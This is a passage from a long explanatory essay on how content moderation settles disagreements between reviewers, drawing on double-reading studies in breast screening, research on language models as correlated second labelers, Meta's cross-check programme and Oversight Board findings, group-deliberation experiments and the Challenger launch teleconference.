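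A region of the Netherlands used the one-vote rule. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in which either reader could recall a woman and nobody reviewed the disagreements. Of the 612 recalls the second reader added, 82 found cancer and 530 were false alarms. Detection rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings, and false alarms rose from 23.4 to 28.7. That trade-off may be worthwhile when a false alarm means further tests, which were only scans in most of the extra recalls, but it would not be if a false alarm meant surgery.

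#### Why the second reader should work blind

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared English centres where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with centres where they could not, across 1.1 million women. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had recalled her, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8 percent when they could not. If the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

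The effect matters even though it looks small, because it removes the kind of disagreement a tie-breaker is meant to examine. After blind reading, 22.1 percent of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent after non-blind reading. The centres weren't randomly assigned, and first readers also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader worked blind, so blinding may not explain the whole gap. The implication for moderation is still fairly clear. If Karim sees that Ruth has marked a file "fiction" before he reviews it, his vote may not be a fully independent second opinion.

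Results can also depend on which reviewers are paired. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, which covered 11 readers and 83,265 cases, found that pairs' agreement scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Some of that range is due to chance, since one pair shared only 118 cases.

### Language models as second reviewers

Language models make it much cheaper to get a second opinion on a post. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which models label samples of posts at less than a tenth of the cost of people. Before relying on a model for a given policy, Pinterest compares it with the majority vote of three human reviewers. In its tests, a majority vote of three models caught more violations than a typical single model and wrongly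 flagged fewer posts, which closed most of the gap between the single model and a single human reviewer. Pinterest uses these labels only to estimate how much violating content people see, not to take action against posts or users.

Several models may be worth far fewer votes than their number suggests. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. A third of the questions came from those that had divided people most. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

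effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

When the average correlation between two judges' errors is 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent for a panel with independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. On each of the four sets of questions Kohli tried, weighting the votes, including by Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and one with independent errors.

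*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had a similar result with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best model's 90.5 percent, although for 98.4 percent of questions at least one model was right. Newer models won't necessarily fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, as were models from the same developer. These results are consistent with Pinterest's, because a panel can beat a typical model and still lose to the best one.

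Pairing a model with a person might make the reviews more independent, but the result then depends heavily on who settles their disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested such a pairing on past mammograms from 45,602 women in London. They replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI system's and had 22 human readers, working in pairs, decide the cases that needed settling. Final accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. Initial readings by people fell by almost half, but the number of cases to settle rose by 53 percent.

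The AI's advantage largely disappeared when people settled the disagreements. Of the cancers that doctors had originally found only at the next screening round, about three years later, the human-AI pair had flagged 34 percent and two human readers had flagged 13 percent. After the disagreements were settled, those figures fell to 8.1 and 5.5 percent. The human pairs who settled them overruled the AI on 93 women who did turn out to have cancer. They often had some reason to, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that Warren and colleagues could check. A human tie-breaker will probably also overrule a model that flags the novelist, sometimes wrongly, unless the model can point to the right passages.

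### Meta's change in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would require several reviewers to agree on more removals, and that it would use language models for a second assessment of some content before acting. It wanted to remove fewer posts by mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been wrong.

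Requiring agreement brings a company's results closer to the unanimity row of the table above, with fewer wrongful actions and more missed harm. Meta also began using language models to remove items from the review queue when the models classified them, with high confidence, as breaking no rule. No person votes on those items, and any error is a missed harm.

Meta's later reports give figures for both kinds of error. The violent content column gives the share of Facebook views that were of violent and graphic content.

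| Period | Wrongful removals | Violent content | Meta's explanation for violent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | US mistakes down by over 75% | Up | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | Under 10% of Facebook removals | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how samples were labelled |
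| Late 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Spring 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Wrongful removals clearly fell, but it's impossible to tell from the figures how much the extra reviewers contributed. Meta also switched off error-prone automated systems, required more certainty from others, and began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. It had also relaxed its hate speech policies, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out, which left fewer rules under which it could wrongly remove a post.

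Social Media Today objected that a company that removes less inevitably makes fewer mistakes. Judging by Meta's own numbers, this seems to explain much of the improvement. If one or two in ten removals were wrong at first and about one in ten were wrong later, the error rate at best halved. For the number of mistakes to fall by 75 percent, Meta must also have cut its removals by half or more. This estimate assumes that the United States, where Meta measured the 75 percent fall, resembles the rest of the world. The estimate is consistent with the Ynetnews article *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, which says that Meta halved the amount of harmful content its systems removed automatically.

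The evidence on missed harm is harder to interpret. The share of views going to violent content roughly tripled between late 2024 and spring 2026, but the change in labelling in summer 2025 makes the earlier and later figures hard to compare. The clearest evidence comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), in which the company attributed that quarter's rise in violent content to its efforts to reduce mistakes and said it had since taken steps to limit the increase.

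Critics point to larger effects. An outside report described by Ynetnews found that hateful comments aimed at lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change, while bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. Abuse of politicians also rises and falls with political events, so these counts can't show how much of the increase Meta caused. The Oversight Board asked Meta to examine the human rights impact of its January changes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*.

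In the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of removals on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These averages cover every removal, most of which were probably easy to decide, and they leave out posts that stayed up because one reviewer objected to removing them. To learn whether those objections were right, Meta would have to record the cases on which reviewers split and check later how they turned out, as the Norwegian researchers did.

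## How a disputed case moves up the company

When reviewers' votes don't settle a case, someone with more expertise or authority has to decide it. Facebook's arrangements for this are the best known, because a contractor's manual leaked in 2012, former staff later described how they had worked, and the Oversight Board spent more than a year examining one part of the system.

### Facebook's three tiers

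In the early 2010s Facebook had three tiers of moderators. The frontline tier did most of the daily work, much of it from call centres in countries such as India and the Philippines. Supervisors and specialists made up the second tier and also checked a random sample of frontline decisions. The top tier consisted mostly of lawyers and policy staff at the company's American offices.

A frontline moderator at Facebook could remove a post, leave it up or escalate it. User reports of a suicide risk or an imminent attack could go straight to the second tier. Facebook also often gave the same post to several frontline moderators. If they disagreed, a second-tier moderator reassessed it, even when each of them felt certain. Because Facebook mostly reviewed posts after publication, a disputed post normally stayed visible until somebody decided to remove it.

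The contractor oDesk had written the leaked manual as its own approximation of Facebook's rules. The manual required moderators to escalate credible threats, self-harm, Holocaust denial, attacks on Atatürk and maps of Kurdistan, among other things. A map of Kurdistan is easy to recognise, so difficulty can't be the only reason for the list. Facebook presumably wanted its own staff to make the decisions that might get it into trouble with a government.

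The manual counted a threat as credible if it was possible to carry out and gave three of four details: time, place, method and target. A threat to stab a named woman at a frat party passed this test, but a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve did not. The novelist's messages mention a gun, a named industrial estate and a weekday morning, so Ruth would have to escalate his file even though she believes it is fiction. She could refuse only by arguing that a character's plan isn't a threat at all, which would return her and Karim to their original disagreement. The checklist is crude, but it makes it hard for one confident reviewer to close a case with obvious warning signs.

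One second-tier supervisor, who left in 2012, recalled that there were few levels between moderators and headquarters and that any doubtful case went up the chain. The company was much smaller then, and a frontline contractor might have remembered it differently than a supervisor did. The rules lasted longer than this structure, and training documents that the Guardian published in 2017 were very similar to the 2012 manual.

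Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) described a route with more specialised first reviewers. Software sent each report to a team trained in the relevant language or type of violation, which could pass it to an escalations group or to the people who wrote the policy. Meta's *How review teams work*, updated in November 2024, describes much the same path. For example, a post goes to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge if software can't tell whether it is bullying, and they can pass it to experts in Global Operations or Content Policy. Meta sometimes gives reviewers background, such as a note that some people use a particular slur about themselves. The page includes no time limits and doesn't explain who decides if the experts also disagree.

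### Meetings about edge cases

In a small company, the next step up may be a weekly "edge cases" meeting. According to TSPA, the people who attend are often generalists who have to cover everything from pornography to impersonation.

Suppose Ruth and Karim bring the novelist's file to such a meeting. Everyone there can read the full conversations, so the decision doesn't depend on how either of them summarises the case. The group can decide what to do about the man and then amend the rule, perhaps by requiring a specialist to review any question about police response times at a real place, even if it's for a story. Ruth and Karim both hear the decision and the reasons for it.

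A weekly meeting can be too slow. A case that comes up the day after one waits six days for the next, which is far too long if someone is planning an attack, so a small team still needs a person it can call at once. Generalists may also know little about assessing threats, and they won't learn it by talking to each other for longer.

Facebook's nearest equivalent, described in Meta's *Community Standards and Enforcement*, was a meeting with published minutes that the Content Policy team held every two weeks to discuss possible changes to the public standards. A moderator's difficult case could serve there as an example of a gap in the rules, but a policy meeting held every two weeks is a poor place to decide what should happen to one post.

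Meta also has a process for learning from enforcement failures. If a list of slurs is missing a word, Meta says it updates its internal documents and trains reviewers to apply the change. If the public standards don't cover a type of harmful content, it works with outside experts to rewrite them.

### Cross-check

Meta has disclosed much more about a special route for prominent users, largely under pressure. Since 2013 it has given some users' posts extra review before removing them, in a programme now called cross-check. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* says the aim is to prevent the wrongful removals that carry the highest risk. Qualifying accounts include those of politicians, publishers, human rights defenders and high-value advertisers. In October 2021 the lists held about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages. Until September 2020,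 most employees could add to the lists.

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on Meta's cross-check program using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes up to five reviews for a post by someone on the program's lists.

| Review | What sends the post there | Who takes part | Can they order removal? |
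|---|---|---|---|
| First review | Software detects it or a user reports it | Software or a frontline reviewer | No |
| Regional team | The first review finds a violation | Staff and contractors who know the language and region | No |
| Early Response Team | The regional team also finds a violation | Policy specialists who can make exceptions, for example for newsworthy posts | Yes |
| Enhanced review | An extreme edge case, a significant risk, or disagreement within the company | The specialists, joined by content policy, public policy, communications and legal staff | Yes |
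| Global leadership | Serious legal, regulatory or safety risk, a risk that a country will block the service, or very little time | Senior executives | Yes |

If reviewers at any stage find no violation, the process ends and the post stays up. A post is removed only after at least three findings of a violation in a row, so cross-check works like the unanimity rule, with the votes taken one after another. In the earlier example, three reviewers who all had to agree caught 51 violations out of 100, and five would catch 33. Actual reviewers probably agree more often than this, because the later ones know that a colleague has already found a violation and have more expertise. Still, each extra review is another chance for a violating post to be wrongly cleared, and no further review follows to correct the mistake.

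Meta knowingly accepted this bias. It told the Board that preventing wrongful removals was generally more important than limiting views of violating posts, because of "the perception of censorship." Scale is also a reasonable argument for this choice. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. Some would affect journalists in war zones or officials giving information during a disaster, and an appeal decided a week later would be little use to their readers.

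#### How long it took

Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. Final decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days in the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and one post stayed in the queue for 222 days.

The Board understood that posts remained fully visible throughout this process. Meta says that most views come while a post is fresh, so removing it after 12 days prevents few of them. The Board's clearest example is the footballer Neymar, who, according to the Wall Street Journal, posted intimate images of someone without their consent. The Guardian reported that the video was online for more than a day and, according to an internal review, had 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before it came down. Meta blamed a backlog. The violation was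 clear, with no moral or factual disagreement to resolve, but the process delayed its removal by treating it like a difficult case because of who had posted it.

A company can more easily justify a slow review of a disputed post if it hides the post in the meantime, though this keeps the post from readers even if it is lawful news. Hiding a private conversation with a chatbot does little good. If the novelist is dangerous, he may act before the company decides, whether or not he can still see his old messages.

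#### What the overturn rate measures

Meta's main evidence that cross-check worked was the overturn rate, the share of posts initially judged to be violations that the extra review found to be within the rules. For listed users, it ranged from 30 to 90 percent over different periods of about a year. Cross-check prevented many wrongful removals when the rate was 90 percent, but mostly gave violating posts more time online when it was 30 percent.

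An overturn rate shows how often later reviewers disagreed with the first one, not who was right. A high rate could come from careless first reviews, or from specialists who were reluctant to remove a celebrity's post. The audit scores in Phoenix had the same weakness. According to the Oversight Board, Meta gave it no evidence that the company tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta could find out by giving a sample of the posts to reviewers who don't know the user's identity or the earlier decisions.

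### Posts that wait too long for a second review

In late 2021 Meta added a second part to cross-check, General Secondary Review, for which any user's post could qualify. When a first review marks a post for removal, software ranks it by factors such as the likelihood of a mistake, the predicted audience and the severity of the penalty. A high-ranking post stays up while it waits for review by the regional team or an outside contractor. It remains up if they find no violation and is usually removed without another review if they find one.

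The regional teams had to handle the listed users first and often had too little time left for everybody else. If nobody reviewed a post in the general queue within two to four days, it expired and Meta applied the original decision. In most of these cases, that was a removal or a warning screen that no second person had considered.

The same staff shortage therefore meant that a listed politician's post stayed up until somebody reviewed it, however long that took, while an ordinary user's post came down when its time ran out, even though Meta's software had flagged it as a possible mistake.

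Reviewers overturned about 80 percent of the general cases they reached in early 2022, and about 70 percent that spring. The posts that expired were probably less likely to be mistakes, since the ranking put likely mistakes nearer the front. But even if they were half as likely to be mistakes as the posts reviewed, the spring figure would imply that about 35 percent of them broke no rule. The Oversight Board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly acting against a significant number of posts this way.

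Without an expiry rule, a backlog can keep harmful posts online indefinitely, as it did for listed users. The problem is letting the original decision stand without recording that nobody checked it. A company that counts expired cases separately can at least see how many promised second opinions it didn't deliver, and which countries or languages those cases came from.

### The Board's criticism and Meta's reply

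The Board concluded that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments, partly because of how Meta ranked the sensitivity of accounts. The highest category was for accounts where a mistake risked reaching the chief executive or chief operating officer. People who could embarrass senior executives thus got more protection, while Meta had no comprehensive way to identify which journalists or human rights defenders in a country needed it.

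In practice, Meta also applied somewhat different rules to listed and unlisted users. Meta lets only specialists apply some policies that depend on context, and only specialists can make exceptions for newsworthy posts. Around 0.01 percent of the content that Meta identified as breaking its rules reached these specialists through cross-check. Cross-check guaranteed that a listed user's post would reach them before any removal. If an unlisted user wrote a violent story that looked like a threat, someone who couldn't apply those exceptions would most likely decide the case.

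Meta's defence is that quality and consistency suffered when it let larger groups of reviewers make context-dependent decisions. That is plausible, given how often trained reviewers disagree. It is a good reason to limit how many people make such decisions, but it doesn't explain why access to those people should depend on fame or advertising revenue.

The Board made 32 numbered recommendations. In its reply, Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, said it would assess the feasibility of one, and declined five.

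| The Board's request | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Don't run the programme with a backlog | Agreed, and promised to clear the existing backlog for listed users |
| Make decisions as fast as possible, with reviewers in the relevant time zones | Agreed in part: it would set time limits, but might not have speakers of every language available around the clock |
| Don't leave potentially severe violations up during extra review | Agreed, and said it already removed some extremely severe content while review was pending |
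| Include language and regional expertise where exceptions are decided | Agreed, wherever possible |
| Keep business considerations out of decisions with human rights implications | Agreed in part: it would refine its safeguards, but business considerations would always be part of its overall work |
| Tell users who report a listed account that special procedures apply | Declined, citing security |
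| Publish the harm caused by delays, such as views of posts later found to break the rules | Declined |

The dispute about business considerations is over who should take part in a difficult decision. The Board wanted the team handling human rights cases to be independent of the public policy staff, who deal with governments. Meta answered that these staff understand local politics, that they are one of several groups consulted, and that no single team determines the outcome. Their knowledge could well help a reviewer in another country interpret a politician's threat. But the same staff may later need that politician's cooperation, which gives them a reason to prefer whichever decision keeps it. Meta could still use their knowledge and reduce this conflict of interest by asking them for a written account of the local facts without asking whether the post should stay up.

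In April 2024 Meta renamed the part for listed users, and it now has a form for asking to be left off the lists, although it won't confirm whether someone was ever on them. It also said it would explore letting listed users' cases fall back to the earlier decision when case volume surged, as general cases already did. That would shorten the longest delays, but it would also let cases involving journalists and dissidents on the lists expire unchecked.

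Meta has put more effort into another system, Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to additional reviewers until a majority agrees. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how far the post has spread and how much harm it might do. Meta reported that the cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to cover more users, and that further investment in this system was one result. Extra reviews at the same level are probably easier to provide in large numbers than a specialist's time. They can correct one reviewer's lapse, but they don't help when all the reviewers lack the same context.

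It is harder to tell whether decisions have become faster. Meta said it would work towards an annual report on cross-check but wouldn't commit to particular figures. Its explanation of the system, marked as updated in November 2024, still gives the number of listed users as of October 2021.

### What AI companies publish

Microsoft's *Reviewer training* gives less detail about how a case moves up the company than OpenAI's published outline of its review stages. Microsoft teaches its human reviewers how to apply its policies and the reasons behind them, audits decisions periodically, and gives extra training to teams that specialise in harms such as child sexual exploitation. The page does not explain what a reviewer should do when unsure, what happens when an auditor and a reviewer disagree, or who can make the final decision.

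Training people in the reasons for a rule may help with cases like the novelist's that its writers didn't foresee. But if Ruth and Karim both understand the reasons and still disagree, they need to know whom to call and how soon that person must answer. A company could publish the roles involved, the time limits and whether the account stays active in the meantime. This wouldn't help anyone evade detection, because it wouldn't reveal which phrases trigger a flag.

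Meta's greater openness was partly involuntary. It didn't mention its cross-check programme when it referred the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts to the Board, and described the programme only in answer to a question. During the later inquiry, it answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions fully, 11 partly and five not at all. Outsiders would know much less about the five reviews, and probably nothing about the 222-day case, if a former employee hadn't released documents and the Board hadn't been able to ask about them.

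### Where escalated cases go wrong

#### Lost context

The people with the authority to decide may know less about a case than the people who sent it. The Oversight Board found that the Early Response Team in cross-check had no language or regional expertise of its own. It relied on translations and background from the regional team. A translation error could therefore go unnoticed in every later review, because everyone above the regional team relied on that translation.

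A summary in the same language can do similar damage. If Karim writes the escalation note, it might begin, "User with a grievance against his employer asks about police response times at a real site." Ruth's might begin, "User on the third draft of a novel asks a research question." Both are accurate, but a busy lawyer could decide differently depending on which one they read. It is safer to send both notes with the full conversation and the earlier one about the dismissal, and to mark which facts the reviewers agree on.

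Moving a case up the company doesn't provide facts that nobody there has. Jud Hoffman, who helped write Facebook's early rules, recalled that moderators judging bullying had no access to the history between the two people. Sending such a case to headquarters wouldn't have revealed it. Facebook generally believed a private individual who said that a post was about them and unwelcome, although Hoffman was sure that some users took advantage of this.

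#### Pressure to decide quickly

Escalation takes time that frontline reviewers may not have. At the pace of the Phoenix moderators, writing a five-minute escalation note would take as long as making at least ten ordinary decisions. A reviewer with a daily target has a reason to guess rather than escalate, particularly when either answer would look defensible in an audit.

Accuracy targets can have the opposite effect. If escalated cases don't count towards a reviewer's score, the reviewer can protect that score by escalating every difficult case, and the specialists then get more cases than they can handle. Which pressure is stronger depends on how the vendor counts escalations. A company could reduce both by giving reviewers separate time for escalating cases and judging reviewers on whether the specialist found their question reasonable, regardless of the final decision.

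Asking a colleague first would prevent some unnecessary escalations. But Blackwell found that moderation workers often feel overburdened and isolated from their closest peers. A contractor in that position may have no quick way to learn that a colleague at the next desk has already had the same case.

#### No answer for the reviewer

As Meta describes it, cross-check ends with a decision to keep or remove the post, with no step for telling the first reviewer what the specialists decided or why. The reviewer may learn this later from revised training material, but only if the case led to a revision. If lawyers clear the novelist for reasons specific to his conversations, the written rule stays the same, and Karim has no way to know that he should treat the next such file differently.

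Reviewers who get no answer could also become less willing to ask. Someone who has escalated twenty cases and heard nothing about any of them may reasonably suspect that nobody reads the notes. Replying with the decision and one sentence of explanation would take little time compared with the specialist's review, and it would be more useful to Ruth than a lower accuracy score.

Recent staff cuts at Meta add a more basic problem, which is finding someone to handle the case. Employees described in Harrison Dupré's article said that some moderation teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact teams about an issue and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach anybody who could help with a highly nuanced case.

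## What discussion does to a split judgment

When Ruth and Karim can't agree, the obvious next step is to have them discuss the case with colleagues. Discussion usually increases agreement. It is harder to find out whether the agreed answer is more likely to be right, because companies rarely let outsiders observe their trust and safety discussions and often never learn the right answer themselves. Researchers know more about discussions among scientists who award grants, volunteers in laboratory studies, and the engineers who debated whether to launch a space shuttle.

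### Four panels and the same applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses panels of scientists to judge applications for research money. Real meetings are confidential, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, set up and filmed four mock panels. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers and gave them 25 real cancer research applications with the names changed. Before the meeting, three panel members read each application closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each. The three readers announced their final scores, and the other members scored privately.

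Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three readers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Before the meeting, a panel's three readers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Afterwards they agreed much more, but separate panels that had discussed the same application agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

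One application, given the pseudonym Molloy, had an average score of 3.0 in each of two panels before they met. In one panel, all three readers had moved to a 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that members had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very high score. One reader changed to a 5, and the other two followed at once. In the other panel, the readers' average was still 3.0 at the end, a difference that no one could have seen from the first panel's unanimous score.

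Some of the whole panel's agreement in the table came from the procedure itself, because members who hadn't read an application closely were expected to score it within the three readers' range or announce that they were going outside it. The scores from before the meetings also cover all 25 applications, while the later ones cover only those that a panel discussed. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was already about zero beforehand, so the meetings had hardly any consensus to destroy, but they also failed to create one. Among the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between panels' average scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, a change just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

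In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) examined individual reviewers' scores and written comments and concluded that an application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. According to UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers had no common way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score. Ruth and Karim could similarly list the same worrying details about the novelist and reach different overall judgments. Pier wondered whether reviewers might do better not to meet at all.

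Other research on grants is less stark. The 2017 paper describes a Finnish experiment in which 30 reviewers, randomly divided between two panels, judged the same 65 applications. Discussion didn't make the scores more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, European Union reviewers, usually in groups of three, agreed closely both before and after their consensus meetings, so there was little disagreement for the meetings to resolve.

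The applications in the Pier studies were also unusually similar in quality. All of them eventually won funding, some only after a second attempt, and reviewers find it harder to agree on a ranking when none of the applications are terrible. The studies are therefore a poor guide to routine moderation, which includes plenty of obvious spam, but a better guide to escalated cases, because the obvious ones have already been removed.

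In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers' stable habits accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement, which suggests that a company wouldn't solve the problem by retraining its harshest reviewers. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1 percent, and most of the rest was unexplained. Some applications attract disagreement whoever reads them, and the novelist's file probably would too.

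### Facts that only one person knows

Nobody can look up the true merit of a grant application, so these studies measure agreement rather than accuracy. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) instead used a task in which one answer was better than the others. Students in groups of four chose one of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. Each candidate also had four bad points.

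In the groups that received all the information, 67 percent of the students preferred A before the discussion, and 83 percent of the groups chose A.

In other groups, each student read about all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. Each member read a different two, so the group together still had all the information. The researchers also split up the bad points of one or both rivals, which made those rivals look better than they were. The students needed only to tell each other what they had read, and the researchers had warned them that others in the group might have different information. Yet only 18 percent of these 38 groups chose A.

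Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a 40 percent chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four comes up 87 percent of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁴ ≈ 0.87

A fact known to only one person comes up 40 percent of the time. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so the person who knows a useful fact may have no reason to raise it. A student who had read two good things and four bad things about A would probably argue for B. After the discussion, the students in these groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, but no more of its bad points. Most of them had read those good points before they met.

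A lone dissenter had almost no influence. When three members initially preferred one candidate and the fourth preferred another, 24 of 25 groups chose the majority's candidate, and none chose the dissenter's. The seven groups that chose A despite the divided information all had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

Suppose four reviewers meet about the novelist, and only Karim has seen the conversation about the novelist's dismissal. The other three have read three weeks of messages about dialogue and first chapters, so they will probably spend most of the meeting on those. Karim may mention the dismissal once without anyone taking it up. A vote before the meeting would have gone three to one against him, and a vote afterward would probably go the same way, with everyone more confident.

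Later studies found the same pattern. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decision. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best answer when the key facts were divided among them than when everyone had all the facts.

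These experiments divide the facts in the most misleading way possible. In ordinary work, the facts that everybody knows often point in the right direction, so a group that concentrates on them will do well enough. It may also help if members know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everybody had the same evidence, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when important clues were divided among members. This is unpromising for escalation, which often brings together specialists, lawyers and policy staff who have different information and may barely know one another.

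### Groups that already lean one way

Discussion can also change how strongly people hold a view. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students what they thought of President de Gaulle and of Americans, then had them discuss both in groups. The students' fairly favourable opinion of de Gaulle improved, and their somewhat negative opinion of Americans got worse. Psychologists use the term group polarization when a group whose members lean the same way moves further in that direction after talking.

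One explanation for why discussion strengthens a group's initial preference, which Stasser and Titus attribute to Burnstein and Vinokur, is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favour. In one of their examples, an option has seven arguments for it and four against. Each of three people knows five of the arguments for it and all four against, so each slightly prefers it. If they share everything they know, each learns the other two arguments for the option and prefers it more strongly. This is a reasonable response to new arguments. But people may also adjust their views to fit in with the group, and they can mistake one argument repeated by three colleagues for three separate arguments.

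*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) tested how discussion changes judgments about punishment. Members of more than 500 mock juries individually judged how severely to punish a company for injuring someone, then agreed on a verdict. When juries rated severity on a numerical scale, discussion tended to make initially harsh juries harsher and initially lenient juries more lenient. When they set an amount of money, discussion tended to raise it. In 27 percent of juries, the amount was at least as high as the highest figure any member had chosen alone.

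An effect like this could turn a cautious leaning towards a ban into a call to the police. The effect wouldn't occur in a meeting of Ruth and Karim alone, since they don't lean the same way. It could occur if Karim's case went to a team that investigates violence all day, or if Ruth's went to one that handles complaints from wrongly banned writers.

Polarization may also help explain why separate groups move apart. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups from their own city. Opinions within each group became more alike. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two cities ended further apart. The NIH panels had no such difference in politics, but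 small differences in who spoke first or what the chair said could have started them in different directions.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers and managers discussed by telephone whether the space shuttle Challenger could safely launch the next morning. The discussion is unusually well documented because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later questioned the participants.

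A contractor, Morton Thiokol, had built the shuttle's booster rockets in sections. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between sections so that hot gas couldn't escape. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F, far colder than for any earlier flight. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal a joint in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

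The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Boisjoly and colleagues showed that black soot had leaked past a seal during a launch the previous January, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked during a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that much more had leaked in the cold launch, but he had no figures to prove that temperature was the cause. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

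NASA's managers objected to Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, argued that the data didn't justify a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, but it had to defend its position to its most important customer. A unanimity rule in moderation gives a lone reviewer the same power and could expose that person to similar pressure.

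Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly said that Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, opened by calling for a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision, and Boisjoly said nobody polled the engineers.

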